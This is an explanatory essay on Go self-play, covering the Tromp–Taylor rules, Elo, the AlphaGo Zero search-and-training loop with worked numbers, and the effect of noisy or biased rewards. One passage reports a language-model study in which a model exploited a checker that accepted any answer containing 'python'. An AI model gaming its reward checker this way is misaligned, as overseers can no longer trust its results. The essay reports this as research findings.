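# Can self-play keep improving a Go program beyond human knowledge, and does Go's clear win condition explain it?

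## Go, self-play and the argument in five premises

Go is a two-player board game that originated in China more than 2,500 years ago. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Since 2017 the strongest Go players have been computer programs that learned by self-play. Each program played both sides of millions of games and learned from the results, without studying human games. It is still unclear whether such a program can keep improving for as long as its owners add computation, and how much of this success comes from Go having rules that determine exactly who has won.

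Self-play is much older than its success in Go. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that could play both sides of the board. He reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn to outplay its programmer in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. In the 1990s TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing itself; Gerald Tesauro led the team, according to IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, combined human games with self-play and beat the Korean professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Experts at the time thought that level of play was at least ten years off, according to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020). AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games.

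### The rules of Go

Go players place stones on the 361 intersections, or points, of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black moves first. On each turn a player either places one stone on an empty point or passes. Stones never move after they are placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When a player occupies the last liberty of an opponent's group, that player removes the whole group from the board.

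Much of the fighting in Go is over whether one side can surround a group this way. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because an enemy stone on either point would have no liberties, while the group would still have the other point as a liberty. Go players call such a group alive, and they call a group that cannot escape capture dead.

Sometimes one player captures a single stone and the other could immediately capture the stone that took it, which would restore the earlier position and start an endless cycle. The rules forbid this. Many tournaments ban only the immediate repeat, while the strictest version bans any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the whole board. Under the strictest version every game must end, since the board has a finite number of arrangements. Perfect play therefore exists in theory, because with unlimited time one could work backwards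 from all the finished games and find the best move in every position.

A game ends when both players pass in succession. John Tromp's web page *The game of Go* states the rules described so far, along with the scoring, in ten numbered lines known as the Tromp–Taylor rules. A player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the number of empty points that only their stones enclose, and the higher score wins. Because moving first is an advantage, White usually receives a fixed number of extra points, called komi. The KataGo test matches in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) used a komi of 7.5, and the half point prevents ties. If Black finishes with 184 points and White with 177, this komi raises White's score to 184.5 and White wins by half a point, which counts the same as winning by fifty.

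Human players rarely carry a game to that stage. They pass once the borders are clear, agree on which stones are dead, and remove them. The core Tromp–Taylor rules have no such agreement. Any stone still on the board counts, so a player who wants a dead stone gone has to capture it. Bill Taylor, Tromp's co-author, says these are the rules a computer or a game theorist needs to know, and the rest is for people's convenience. According to 2024 teaching slides from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college, the Go knowledge that AlphaGo Zero's designers gave it included the legal moves, a stop after two passes or 722 moves, and Tromp–Taylor scoring.

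Japanese rules make Go harder for programs to score. They count surrounded empty points and captured stones, so players lose points if they fill in their own area to capture a dead stone, and the two sides cannot simply play on to settle a dispute. The published rules of KataGo, an open-source program that learns by self-play, address this by adding two cleanup phases after the normal game. In the second phase, players receive a point of compensation per move, so they can capture dead stones without losing points. These rules are meant to match the Japanese rules closely while letting two programs reach a final score without a referee. The clear win condition in computer Go is therefore partly something people built. Programs can also end a game without scoring the board. *SAI* (2019), which describes another self-play Go program, reports that most of its self-play games end by resignation,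 when the program's estimate of its own chances falls below a threshold.

### How to measure a player

Researchers mostly report strength as an Elo rating, a number computed from game results. Only the difference between two ratings means anything. *Impartial Games* (2022) gives the standard formula for the expected score of player A against player B, where R stands for a rating:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

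If A is rated 200 points above B, the exponent is −0.5, and ten to that power is about 0.316. A's expected score is then 1 / 1.316, or 0.76, so A should win about three games in four.

Elo ratings are limited because they depend on who else is playing. *Impartial Games* rated each newly trained program against the programs already stored from the same process, and it warns that such ratings are relative to that pool. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found in preliminary experiments that the ratings of unchanged programs could shift significantly when the set of other programs changed. A rising Elo curve from a self-play run is therefore good evidence that later versions beat earlier ones, but weaker evidence that they would beat opponents from outside the run. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026)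 puts top human professionals at around 3,600 to 3,800 and AlphaGo Zero at 5,185, but it takes the two figures from different sources, so the gap between them is a rough guide at best.

Handicap stones give a second measure. The weaker player takes Black and places an agreed number of stones before White's first move, traditionally one for each rank between the players and seldom more than nine. Over a short match, a program that wins 99% of its even games against a professional looks nearly the same as one that wins 99.9%. The number of stones the professional needs for an even contest distinguishes the two programs much better. One can also ask how many stones a professional would need against a perfect player, a question with no obvious answer in Elo.

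### What self-play is, and what it is not

These Go programs use a neural network with two outputs. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, as a first guess at where to play. The value network estimates who will win from the current position. AlphaGo used two separate networks and AlphaGo Zero merged them, but the two outputs are still called networks. Before choosing a move, the program also searches ahead through continuations that the network suggests.

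Training then goes in rounds. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero starts with random network weights and plays games against itself, using search to choose every move. It stores each position with the search's move probabilities and the eventual winner. Training moves the network's policy closer to the search's choices and its value estimate closer to the actual result. The adjusted network plays the next games. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe the gain from each round as small, but the next round starts from better games.

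Researchers do not always use the term "self-play" consistently. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as an agent interacting with copies or past versions of itself. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of similar methods outside board games, found that some authors applied the term to single-player tasks in which a program tries to beat its own earlier result, and that others used it with no apparent link to either idea. In Go, the relevant sense is the narrow one, in which a system plays both sides of a game and learns from the games it generates.

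A program can also learn by imitating human games, as the original AlphaGo did at first. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own*, its makers trained it to copy moves from 100,000 games by top amateurs. Imitation needs good games but no search or winner. However, the copied moves are only as good as the people who played them, and Silver and colleagues warn that human data may limit how good the system can become. Satinder Singh, a University of Michigan computer scientist who was not involved in the work, likewise told Quanta Magazine that a program trained to imitate people can at best succeed at that, and will never reach some insights.

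Practice against a fixed opponent has another drawback. A beginner program that trains only against one unchanging expert loses every game at first and has almost nothing to learn from. If it does find a way to win, training rewards whatever works against that expert, including tricks that would fail against anyone else. Game theorists call the end point a best response, the strategy with the highest payoff against a given opponent. In self-play, the opponent is always of comparable skill because it improves along with the learner, as *Beyond Games* points out. The goal is also different. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* describes its program QZero, which also started from random moves, as aiming only at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In Go, that amounts to perfect play by both sides, though aiming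 at an equilibrium does not guarantee reaching it.

### Two answers and five premises

The optimistic answer is that self-play keeps making a program stronger as long as someone adds computation, with no plateau short of perfect play. Silver and Hassabis wrote that their method "is no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", and Quanta Magazine concluded that Go is complex enough that there was "no telling how good" a self-taught program could become. Both statements encourage this view, though neither is quite a claim that improvement will continue all the way to perfect play.

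Sceptics argue that self-play yields only small gains within the distribution of positions that the system happens to explore. The program learns from its own games, so its choice of moves determines which positions it learns from. If neither player ever tries a certain plan, the training data contains nothing about that plan, and more games of the same kind will not help. Zhang and colleagues list convergence to suboptimal strategies among the known limitations of self-play. But AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, so the positions it explored must have changed enormously as it improved, which is a difficulty for the sceptical view. Sceptics and their opponents disagree about whether this change eventually brings in all the positions the program needs to learn from.

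The case for the optimistic answer has five premises.

1. Feedback: the rules settle who has won, without human judgement. Samuel listed a definite goal and definite rules among his reasons for choosing checkers, and he noted that many problems of economic importance have no such rules. He also saw how completely the signal steers the learning. Reverse the sign of the term for piece advantage, he wrote, and the program will learn a better and better game of give-away checkers. The evidence on this premise comes under *What a clear win condition gives a learning system*, and *Self-play where the winner is harder to define* tests it on tasks outside Go.

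2. Better targets: search finds better moves than the network proposes, so there is always something better to imitate. Without that, a network learning from its own games would mostly be copying its own habits. "Always" is the doubtful word, because the search relies on the same network's judgement of positions. *How search gives the network better moves to imitate* takes this up.

3. Headroom: human play leaves much room below perfect play. If professionals were already within a stone of perfection, a program could overtake them and have almost nowhere left to go. Nobody knows what perfect play looks like on the full board, so the evidence has to be indirect. It is in *Whether self-play has passed human knowledge of Go* and *How much room for improvement is left*.

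4. Transitivity: a version that beats its predecessor is stronger in general. Zhang and colleagues define a transitive game as one in which, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is the usual counterexample. A program that moved from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock would beat its predecessor every time and get nowhere. *When beating the previous version is not improvement* asks how far Go resembles this.

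5. Coverage: self-play games reach the positions that matter. These include every position that an opponent can bring about, even an opponent who plays nothing like the program. The test is in *Which positions self-play visits and which it misses*, and *How weak players beat superhuman Go programs* bears on both coverage and transitivity.

If all five premises hold, self-play keeps improving the program, but the program may still stop short of perfect play. Search supplies better moves, game results correct the value estimates, and each new version beats the old one and is therefore stronger against every opponent. This repeats as long as there is room to improve, but the gains may shrink too fast to reach perfection. If they start at 100 Elo points and halve each time, they never end and never add up to more than 200. The premise about better targets must therefore mean that search keeps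 finding improvements of a useful size, and the network keeps learning them, all the way to perfect play.

Of the five premises, only the one about feedback follows directly from Go's win condition. Rock-paper-scissors has an equally clear win condition, but a program that always learns to beat its latest version will keep cycling through the same three moves. A clear win condition may be necessary for self-play's success in Go, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

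## What a clear win condition gives a learning system

Go's win condition is clear in several ways, and another task could share only some of them. Tromp–Taylor scoring gives every final board exactly one score. A program can compute that score without a referee and with very little computation. The scoring works as well for a beginner's game as for a game between two programs that no human could beat. Winning under these rules is also the actual goal, whereas many tasks offer only a proxy for a goal that is harder to measure.

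Exact scoring matters most at the start of training. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, and random players pass while fights are still going on. Silver and colleagues say they used Tromp–Taylor scoring in training because Chinese, Japanese and Korean scores are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the borders.

Scoring a Go game from the position where humans stop playing is surprisingly hard for a program. Carta's *A static method for computing the score of a Go game* gives average errors for older programs that tried to do this without playing the games out. CGoban was wrong by 8.66 points and HandTalk by 5.96. Park claimed 4.15 for his own algorithm, but Carta notes that he published too little detail for anyone to check. Half a point can decide a game, so errors of this size would award many close games to the wrong player.

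Tromp–Taylor scoring avoids the problem because players have to capture dead stones themselves, and the penalty for leaving one on the board is large. Suppose Black has surrounded 30 connected points, one of which holds a dead white stone. Under the rules in *The game of Go*, the 29 empty points connect to both colours and count for nobody, while White gets a point for the stone. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, KataGo's self-play games waive the need to capture inside areas that an algorithm can prove would stay safe even if the opponent played there any number of times in a row.

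Scoring a game of Go takes far less computation than playing it. AlphaGo Zero spent about 0.4 seconds on each move, so a game of 150 moves took about a minute, while scoring it takes one pass over 361 points. The scorer also needs no skill at Go, so it cannot fall behind the players as a checker that relies on judgement can. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of automatic checkers used to train language models, describes one that had no answer key. It caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

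### The simulator and the opponent

Go also has a perfect simulator, an advantage often credited to its win condition. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026) describes Go as a game with deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, and points out that a program can plan ahead because it knows the rules exactly. The rules for moving and capturing determine what follows each move, and the scoring rule determines who has won. A task can have a perfect simulator or a clear win condition without having both. For example, a hospital can record exactly whether a patient survived, but it cannot rerun the illness with a different treatment.

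A simulator is easier to replace than a clear win condition. Dean notes that MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2020, learned to plan without being given the rules. It built its own model of what moves lead to, but it still learned from results. Without information about who won, even a program with a complete list of legal moves would have no basis for choosing one over another.

The other advantage is the opponent of matching strength that self-play provides. If a player wins with probability p, the result of one game carries this much information, in bits:

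H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is 1 for an even game and about 0.08 for a game that one side wins 99% of the time, so a beginner who keeps losing to an expert gets less than a tenth of the information per game that an even match would provide. A hard puzzle with an exact answer does not adjust to the learner's level. Its answer can be checked perfectly, but a program that fails every attempt gets the same result each time.

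### Feedback, coverage and scale

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) describes what a program needs to improve inside a closed system, one that takes in nothing from outside. An outside observer judges how good the program is, but the program never receives those judgements. It has to learn from a proxy, a signal inside the system that stands in for the observer. Schaul uses self-play as a standard example, with who won the game as the proxy.

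Schaul names three conditions: feedback, coverage and scale. Feedback has to agree with the observer's judgement, keep agreeing as the program changes, and carry enough information to learn from in the time available. Coverage means that the program's own experience must continue to include everything the observer cares about. Scale means enough computation and memory. Schaul treats scale as a practical problem that growing computer power may solve, and feedback and coverage as limits in principle. His paper is an argument without experiments, but it explains why feedback matters so much, since a program uses feedback to correct its behaviour and nothing inside a closed system can correct the feedback if it is wrong.

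In Go the proxy and the observer's judgement are almost the same. They can differ because Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero with Tromp–Taylor scoring but scored its test matches under Chinese rules. The two scoring methods agree once the players have closed the borders and captured the dead stones. They can disagree if a program passes too early, and one attack in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) exploits this (see *How weak players beat superhuman Go programs*).

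Schaul also warns that even if the feedback never ranks a worse behaviour above a better one, the program may never find the better one. The scoring rule could correctly reward a brilliant opening, but only after somebody had played it. KataGo's training had a small version of this problem, which a better scoring rule would not have fixed. Like AlphaGo Zero, the program mixes random noise into its move probabilities so that it sometimes considers moves it would normally ignore. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* reports that in informal tests, some of these moves were good but looked bad at first, so the search dropped them before discovering their value. KataGo's training therefore forced a minimum number of look-ahead steps on every such move that the search had tried at all.

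### Noise and bias

How much would it matter if the recorded winner were sometimes wrong? Suppose each game's result is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a careless scorekeeper flips it at random with probability e. If the true result is z, the average recorded result is

(1 − e)z + e(−z) = (1 − 2e)z

As long as e is below one half, this shrinks every move's average by the same factor and leaves the ranking of the moves unchanged. If move A wins 55% of games and move B wins 50%, then with e = 0.1, A's recorded win rate falls to 54% and B's stays at 50%. A still leads, but by 4 percentage points instead of 5.

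A smaller gap takes more games to detect. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so the number needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 1.56 for e = 0.1. Making the gap between A and B twice its standard error takes about 800 games with each move if the records are right, and about 1,250 with the careless scorekeeper. At e = 0.4 the factor is 25. At e = 0.5 the records contain no information, and beyond that the ranking reverses, which is how Samuel's checkers program would have learned the give-away game. The factor of 1.56 applies to roughly even positions. Where both moves win about 90% of the time, it is closer to 2.6, because false losses add proportionally more random variation when nearly all the true results are wins.

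Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a similar result for language models that learn from automatically checked answers. Their key quantity is J, which is 1 minus the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers, minus the rate at which it rejects right ones. For the careless scorekeeper both rates are e, so J is the same 1 − 2e. If p is the share of wrong answers the model gives, their model of training has p changing at the rate

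dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

where η sets the size of each learning step and σ is the spread of the rewards. When J is positive, wrong answers die out, and noise only makes this slower. When J is negative they take over. In experiments on Python programming tasks, Rad and colleagues found the predicted switch at J = 0. Their equation also contains Schaul's warning: if the model starts out giving only wrong answers, p is 1, the right-hand side is zero, and a perfect checker teaches it nothing.

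Reward errors can do more harm in real training than the equation implies. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies, cite one in which a model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 76% with correct rewards. In the same study, a different model collapsed when 30% were flipped. In another study, with a fixed amount of training and a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points. Noise is harmless in the long run only if the learner can keep training for long enough. A Go program usually can, since it generates its own games and scoring them takes almost no compute.

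Now a judge who likes large captures replaces the careless scorekeeper. He records results correctly, except that when the loser has captured the bigger group, he gives that player the win one time in five. Move A leads to quiet games without big captures, so its record stays at 55%. Move B always captures a large group. It wins half its games, and the judge adds a fifth of the other half, for a recorded 60%. B now ranks above A, and playing more games only makes this wrong ranking more certain. The next version plays B more often, both sides start competing for captures, and the program gets worse at Go while its recorded results against players who choose A improve. The judge gets only 10% of B's games wrong and none of A's, so he makes fewer mistakes than the careless scorekeeper with e = 0.1.

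After three hours of training, Silver and colleagues report, AlphaGo Zero went greedily after captures like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed a grasp of territory and influence. Chasing captures presumably won games for a while against an equally naive opponent, but once it stopped winning, the results no longer reinforced it. A judge biased toward captures would have kept rewarding the habit, which could have seriously damaged the program's learning.

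The language-model experiments show the same contrast in a more extreme form. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes training a model on a simple task with deliberately faulty checkers. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", the model ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When a similar fault worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Bias therefore does the most harm when the learner can find it and reliably benefit from it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* concludes that neither the overall error rate nor J predicts the outcome, because neither measures whether the errors follow a pattern.

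Even AlphaGo Zero had some wrong labels, because it resigned games that looked lost. Silver and colleagues set the resignation threshold to keep the share of games it could still have won below 5%, which they measured by playing a tenth of the games to the end without resigning. If these errors were random, a 5% error rate would raise the number of games needed by about a quarter. They are probably not quite random, because a program resigns wrongly when its value network underestimates its chance of winning, and the recorded loss then seems to confirm that estimate. The games played to the end partly correct this.

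### Agreement, margins and beauty

Japanese scoring lacks several properties that make Tromp–Taylor scoring useful. *The Japanese Rules of Go* (1989), the official rules of Japan's main Go association, the Nihon Ki-in, require players to apply them in "good sense and mutual trust". Two passes stop the game, but it ends only when the players agree which stones are alive. Stones are alive if the opponent cannot capture them, or if capturing them would let their owner play a new stone that the opponent could not capture. This depends on moves that nobody has played, so only someone strong enough to work them out can judge it correctly. If the players cannot agree to end the game because they discover after stopping that one of them had a move that would change the result, both lose.

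Two people can score a Go game by agreement because each has an interest in catching the other's mistakes. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, compares this to two value functions reaching a consensus in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch*. In self-play, both sides use the same value network, so they would agree almost every time, even when they are wrong. If the network misjudged a dead group as alive, both sides would score it that way, and training would reinforce the mistake because the feedback would come from the network itself.

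KataGo avoids this by settling such disputes through play in cleanup phases. Its results match Japanese practice if both players try to maximise their score, apart from some exceptions listed on its rules page. In one rare corner position, called three points without capturing, KataGo's rules usually give three points, while the modern Japanese rules treat the position as a standoff. An update around the start of 2021 corrected another mismatch, which KataGo's designer had decided was a mistake. According to the page, networks trained on the older rules may still misjudge that situation, because they learned what those rules rewarded.

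AlphaGo Zero's reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. By that measure, a safe move that wins 99% of the time by half a point is better than an ambitious one that wins 97% of the time by twenty. A program that follows this measure will give away points when it is ahead, and may win by half a point after leading by twenty. Spectators who find this sloppy are judging it by the margin. Rewarding the margin would change which moves are best. A gamble that wins by 40 points half the time and loses by 10 the other half gains 15 points on average, while a solid move that always wins by 2 gains only 2. A program rewarded for the margin would therefore prefer the gamble, even though it loses half the time. The margin is as exact, automatic and easy to compute as the winner, but it is the wrong target for a program that is supposed to win.

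Suppose the aim were to play beautiful Go, as judged by a panel of professionals. The simulator would still be perfect and the opponent still equally strong, but the judges would disagree and would need time. At one minute per game, a panel would need more than nine years of nonstop work to judge the 4.9 million games that AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days of training. The judges might also be poor at evaluating play beyond their own level. Dean recalls that when AlphaGo played move 37 against Lee Sedol, the commentators almost unanimously said that no human would have chosen it, so a panel with conventional taste could have marked it down.

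The obvious shortcut is to train a network to predict the panel's scores and let it judge the rest. Judging would again be automatic and require little effort, but the goal would become a proxy for the panel's judgment. Schaul points out that a learned stand-in for human preferences can be exploited and is weak on cases unlike those it learned from. Self-play would keep producing such cases, because the program would be looking for whatever the predictor rates highly. That search would find the predictor's errors even if nobody had biased it on purpose.

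### One bit per game

An even game of Go takes 150 moves or more and gives at most one bit of information about who is stronger. The results of all 29 million games in AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run would fit into less than 4 megabytes, about the size of a phone photo. That seems far too little to teach anyone Go, and the learner must also work out which moves deserve credit or blame for the result.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, describes the training of the value network as highly limited by data, with "only one noisy binary result per entire game". One way KataGo addresses this is by searching deeply on only a quarter of its turns and playing the others quickly, so that it finishes more games with the same computation. The policy network learns only from the deeply searched turns.

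The other response was to extract more from each result. The winner in Go depends on the score, and the score depends on who owns each of the 361 points, so KataGo also learns to predict both. Suppose Black loses because the network misjudged one corner. The result alone doesn't show where the error was, but comparing predicted with actual ownership locates it in that corner. In the paper's comparison runs, these extra targets made learning noticeably more efficient, even near the end, when the program was already at about professional strength. Winning remained the goal. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* notes that KataGo's predictions of ownership and of the opponent's next move are used only to speed up training, not to choose moves.

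A Go score can be added up point by point, but checkmate in chess can't be broken down by square. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, still learned chess by self-play. AlphaGo Zero was not trained to predict which player would own each point. Detailed scoring reduces the compute needed for self-play in Go, but a win or loss alone was enough for superhuman play.

The final result was enough partly because the network also learns from search, which supplies a target at every move, a probability for each of the 361 points and for passing. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, this avoids the problem of deciding which moves earned the win. These targets still depend on the win condition, because the search relies on a value network that learned from results. The search also uses the scoring rule directly. When a look-ahead line reaches the end of a game, AlphaGo Zero scores the board and uses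 the true result. Near the end of a game, a search of 1,600 steps can reach many finished boards before choosing a single move, so the program gets far more than one exact result from a game. In the opening, where no look-ahead line reaches the end, the program depends almost entirely on what the value network has already learned.

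## How search gives the network better moves to imitate

The second premise is that search keeps finding better moves than the network proposes. Search relies on the same network's judgement, but it can improve on the network's proposals by doing further calculation. Similarly, someone who knows how to multiply may still have to work out that 17 × 24 is 408, and can then remember the answer. AlphaGo Zero runs a search before every move and trains its network to reproduce the results.

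### One search, step by step

Chess and checkers programs traditionally tried every move to a certain depth. This quickly becomes impractical in Go, where an empty board offers 361 × 360, or about 130,000, ways to play the first two moves. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, examines only a sample of the possible moves. According to Plaat, it upset researchers who had been taught that a program must never skip a move, but it worked much better in Go. The method is named after the casino because early versions judged a position by playing partly random games from there to the end. AlphaGo Zero judges positions with its value network instead.

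The search builds a tree of positions, starting with the one on the board. Each look-ahead step, or simulation, follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates this new position once, giving a probability for each legal move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). A value of +0.4 corresponds to a 70% chance of winning. The program then includes the new value in the average for every move along the path, reversing the sign at each turn because one player's gain is the other's loss.

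At each position on the way down, the program picks the move with the highest score:

Q + c × P × √N_parent / (1 + N)

Q is the average value the search has found so far in positions after the move, from the point of view of the player choosing it. P is the network's probability for the move, also called its prior. N is the number of times the search has tried the move from this position, and N_parent is the number of visits to the position itself. The constant c sets the weight of the second part, which is a bonus for moves with a high P that the search has barely tried. The bonus shrinks as N grows, so whether the search keeps trying a move depends more and more on Q.

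Suppose there are three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. To keep the arithmetic short, every visit to A returns −0.2, every visit to B returns +0.4 and every visit to C returns 0. Let c be 1, let N_parent be 1 plus the visits so far, and let unvisited moves start with Q = 0. (Silver and colleagues leave out the extra 1. It is here so that the priors decide the first choice.)

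| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.17 | B |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | B |

The first simulation visits A, which has the highest probability from the network, and returns a poor value of −0.2. A's score for the second simulation is −0.2 + 0.6 × √2 / 2, or 0.22, which is less than B's 0.3 × √2, or 0.42, so the search visits B. B's results are good, and its score stays the highest through the sixth simulation. By then A's bonus has grown enough that the seventh simulation visits A again, and the last three visit B. After ten simulations, the third move has no visits and B has 8 to A's 2, although the network gave A twice the probability of B.

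C gets its first visit only at simulation 23. With AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations, the visit counts would be about 39, 1,552 and 9. In a real search, the values also change, because each new visit to B goes deeper and may reveal a strong reply.

### From search to training

Silver and colleagues build AlphaGo Zero's training around this search.

1. In every position of a self-play game, the program runs a search with the best network so far.
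2. It divides the visit counts by their total to get a probability for each move. For the first 30 moves of the game it plays in proportion to these, so in the example it would choose B eight times out of ten. After that it plays the most visited move.
3. When the game ends, it scores the board and labels every position with z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
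4. Training adjusts the network on positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games.
5. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. It takes over the job of generating games if it wins more than 55% of them.

The last step guards against training that makes the network worse. When two networks are equally strong, luck typically shifts the win rate over 400 games by about 2.5 percentage points, so an equally strong new network would pass only about once in fifty tries.

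Step 4 makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's value for the position, so the first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. In the second term, π is the list of search probabilities and p is the list of network probabilities. The expression πᵀ log p multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, then adds up the products. With the minus sign in front, this term is smallest when the two lists agree. In the last term, θ is the list of the network's adjustable weights and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. Penalizing this sum discourages extreme weights. The c here is 0.0001 and is unrelated to the c in the selection rule.

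In the example, π is 0.2, 0.8 and 0, while p is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The middle term starts at 1.07 and would fall to 0.50 if the network learned to match the search exactly. If the player chooses B but loses because of a blunder a hundred moves later, z is −1, and training lowers the network's value for the position. The target for the moves doesn't change, so the network still learns to prefer B.

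Anthony, Tian and Barber independently developed a very similar method, which they called expert iteration, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), and tested it on the board game Hex. The expert is a slow, strong search, and the apprentice is a network that learns to predict the expert's moves. The network then guides the search, which makes the next expert stronger. In their version, the apprentice plays quick games by itself, and the expert searches positions taken from those games. In AlphaGo Zero, the search chooses every move, so the training positions come from games played by the search rather than the weaker network. The Hex program also started from scratch and eventually beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion among Hex programs.

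### Where the new knowledge comes from

The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, but a beginner lacks the computation to work it out. Search supplies some of that computation. It tries sequences of moves without playing them in the actual game and uses the rules to work out what follows, including which stones are captured and, if a sequence reaches the end of the game, who wins.

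At the start of training, the value network has learned nothing, so searching with it helps little except near the end of a game. Eric Jang explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that learning spreads from late positions, which are easy to judge because the board is nearly full and little can still change. Once the network judges them well, searches from somewhat earlier positions can reach them and use their values. The network learns the middle of the game last, and it is the hardest part. Jang found it useful to train the value network to a decent level before spending much computation on search, though he warned that nobody had reviewed this finding. He estimates that 50,000 games between random players are enough for a fairly good start on a 9-by-9 board.

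Jang describes training as moving the work of the search into the network. If 1,000 simulations turn a mediocre guess into a good move, and the network learns to guess that move straight away, the next 1,000 simulations start from a better guess. He finds it most remarkable that a network with as few as ten layers can approximate the result of such a deep search in a single pass.

### When search is sure to help

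Silver and colleagues describe their algorithm as an approximate form of policy iteration, a much older method that alternates between estimating how good the current way of playing is and using those estimates to choose better moves. In a game that must end, the exact form of policy iteration is guaranteed to reach perfect play eventually.

With an impossible amount of computation, a computer could work out perfect play in Go from the rules alone. It would start with a table that lists a move for every situation that can occur. In each round, it would replace every move with the one that gives the best result if both players follow the current table from then on. After one round, the table would be perfect wherever the game has at most one move left, because the scoring rule determines the result of each option. After two rounds, it would be perfect wherever at most two moves are left, because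 the moves that follow are already right. AlphaGo Zero limited games to 722 moves, so under that limit the whole table would be perfect after at most 722 rounds.

AlphaGo Zero falls short of this ideal because its values are estimates, its searches skip most moves, and it updates only on positions that its games reach. It also uses a network in place of a table too large to store, so correcting the network's output for one position can make its output for another worse.

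If the search skips moves, its target can be worse than the network's priors. If the network in the example drew its moves at random from its priors, their average value would be 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0 = 0. Moves drawn from the target after ten simulations would average 0.28. But after a single simulation, the target puts all its weight on A, which has a value of −0.2. A network trained on that target would get worse, even though every value in the search was correct.

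Danihelka, Guez and colleagues addressed this flaw in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (2022). They point out that AlphaZero can fail to improve its network if the search doesn't visit every move available in the position. Their version, Gumbel AlphaZero, draws a set of different moves at random, favouring those the network likes, and spends its visits on these. (The Gumbel distribution is the kind of random noise that makes the draw work.) It then computes the training target from the values rather than from the visit counts:

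new probability of a move ∝ P × exp(σ(q))

where q is the estimated value of the move and σ is any function that rises with q. An unvisited move gets the network's average value for the position as its q, so the search neither rewards nor punishes it for having been left out. In the example, with σ(q) = 2q, the probabilities become about 0.34, 0.57 and 0.09, and the average value rises from 0 to 0.16.

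This target shifts probability from worse-than-average moves to better-than-average ones, so it cannot lower the average, even if the search has visited only a few moves. Danihelka and colleagues report that the method matched the best earlier results in Go and chess and did considerably better than its predecessors when the search was short. But the proof assumes that the values are correct, and changing how the search distributes its visits cannot make them correct.

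In his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Eric Jang called AlphaGo's search a heuristic that works in practice but is guaranteed to beat the network only as the number of simulations goes to infinity. The page that introduces the interview, *Eric Jang*, makes the stronger claim that the search suggests "a strictly better action every single move". Jang gave an example of how the search can fail. If a program resigns so early that its recent training games contain no endings, its value network gradually forgets how to judge late positions. The search then carries these bad values back up the tree and may turn the network away from a move that was already right.

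### When the loop stalls

Training also stops making progress on a position once the search returns the same move probabilities as the network. Suppose the network in the example learns its target perfectly, so that its priors become 0.2, 0.8 and 0. Another ten simulations with the same values all go to B. Once the network learns that result, B's prior is 1 and every later search also picks only B. This does no harm if B is the best move. But if C is best and the network has undervalued it, the search will never visit C, because its prior is now zero. AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the priors partly to prevent this (see *Which positions self-play visits and which it misses*).

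Errors shared by many of the network's value estimates are harder for search to correct. Search averages these estimates, which cancels random errors but not a bias they all share. If the network overrates every position that contains a certain doomed group by 0.3, the average of 10,000 such positions is also 0.3 too high, so the search result has the same error as the network's own estimate.

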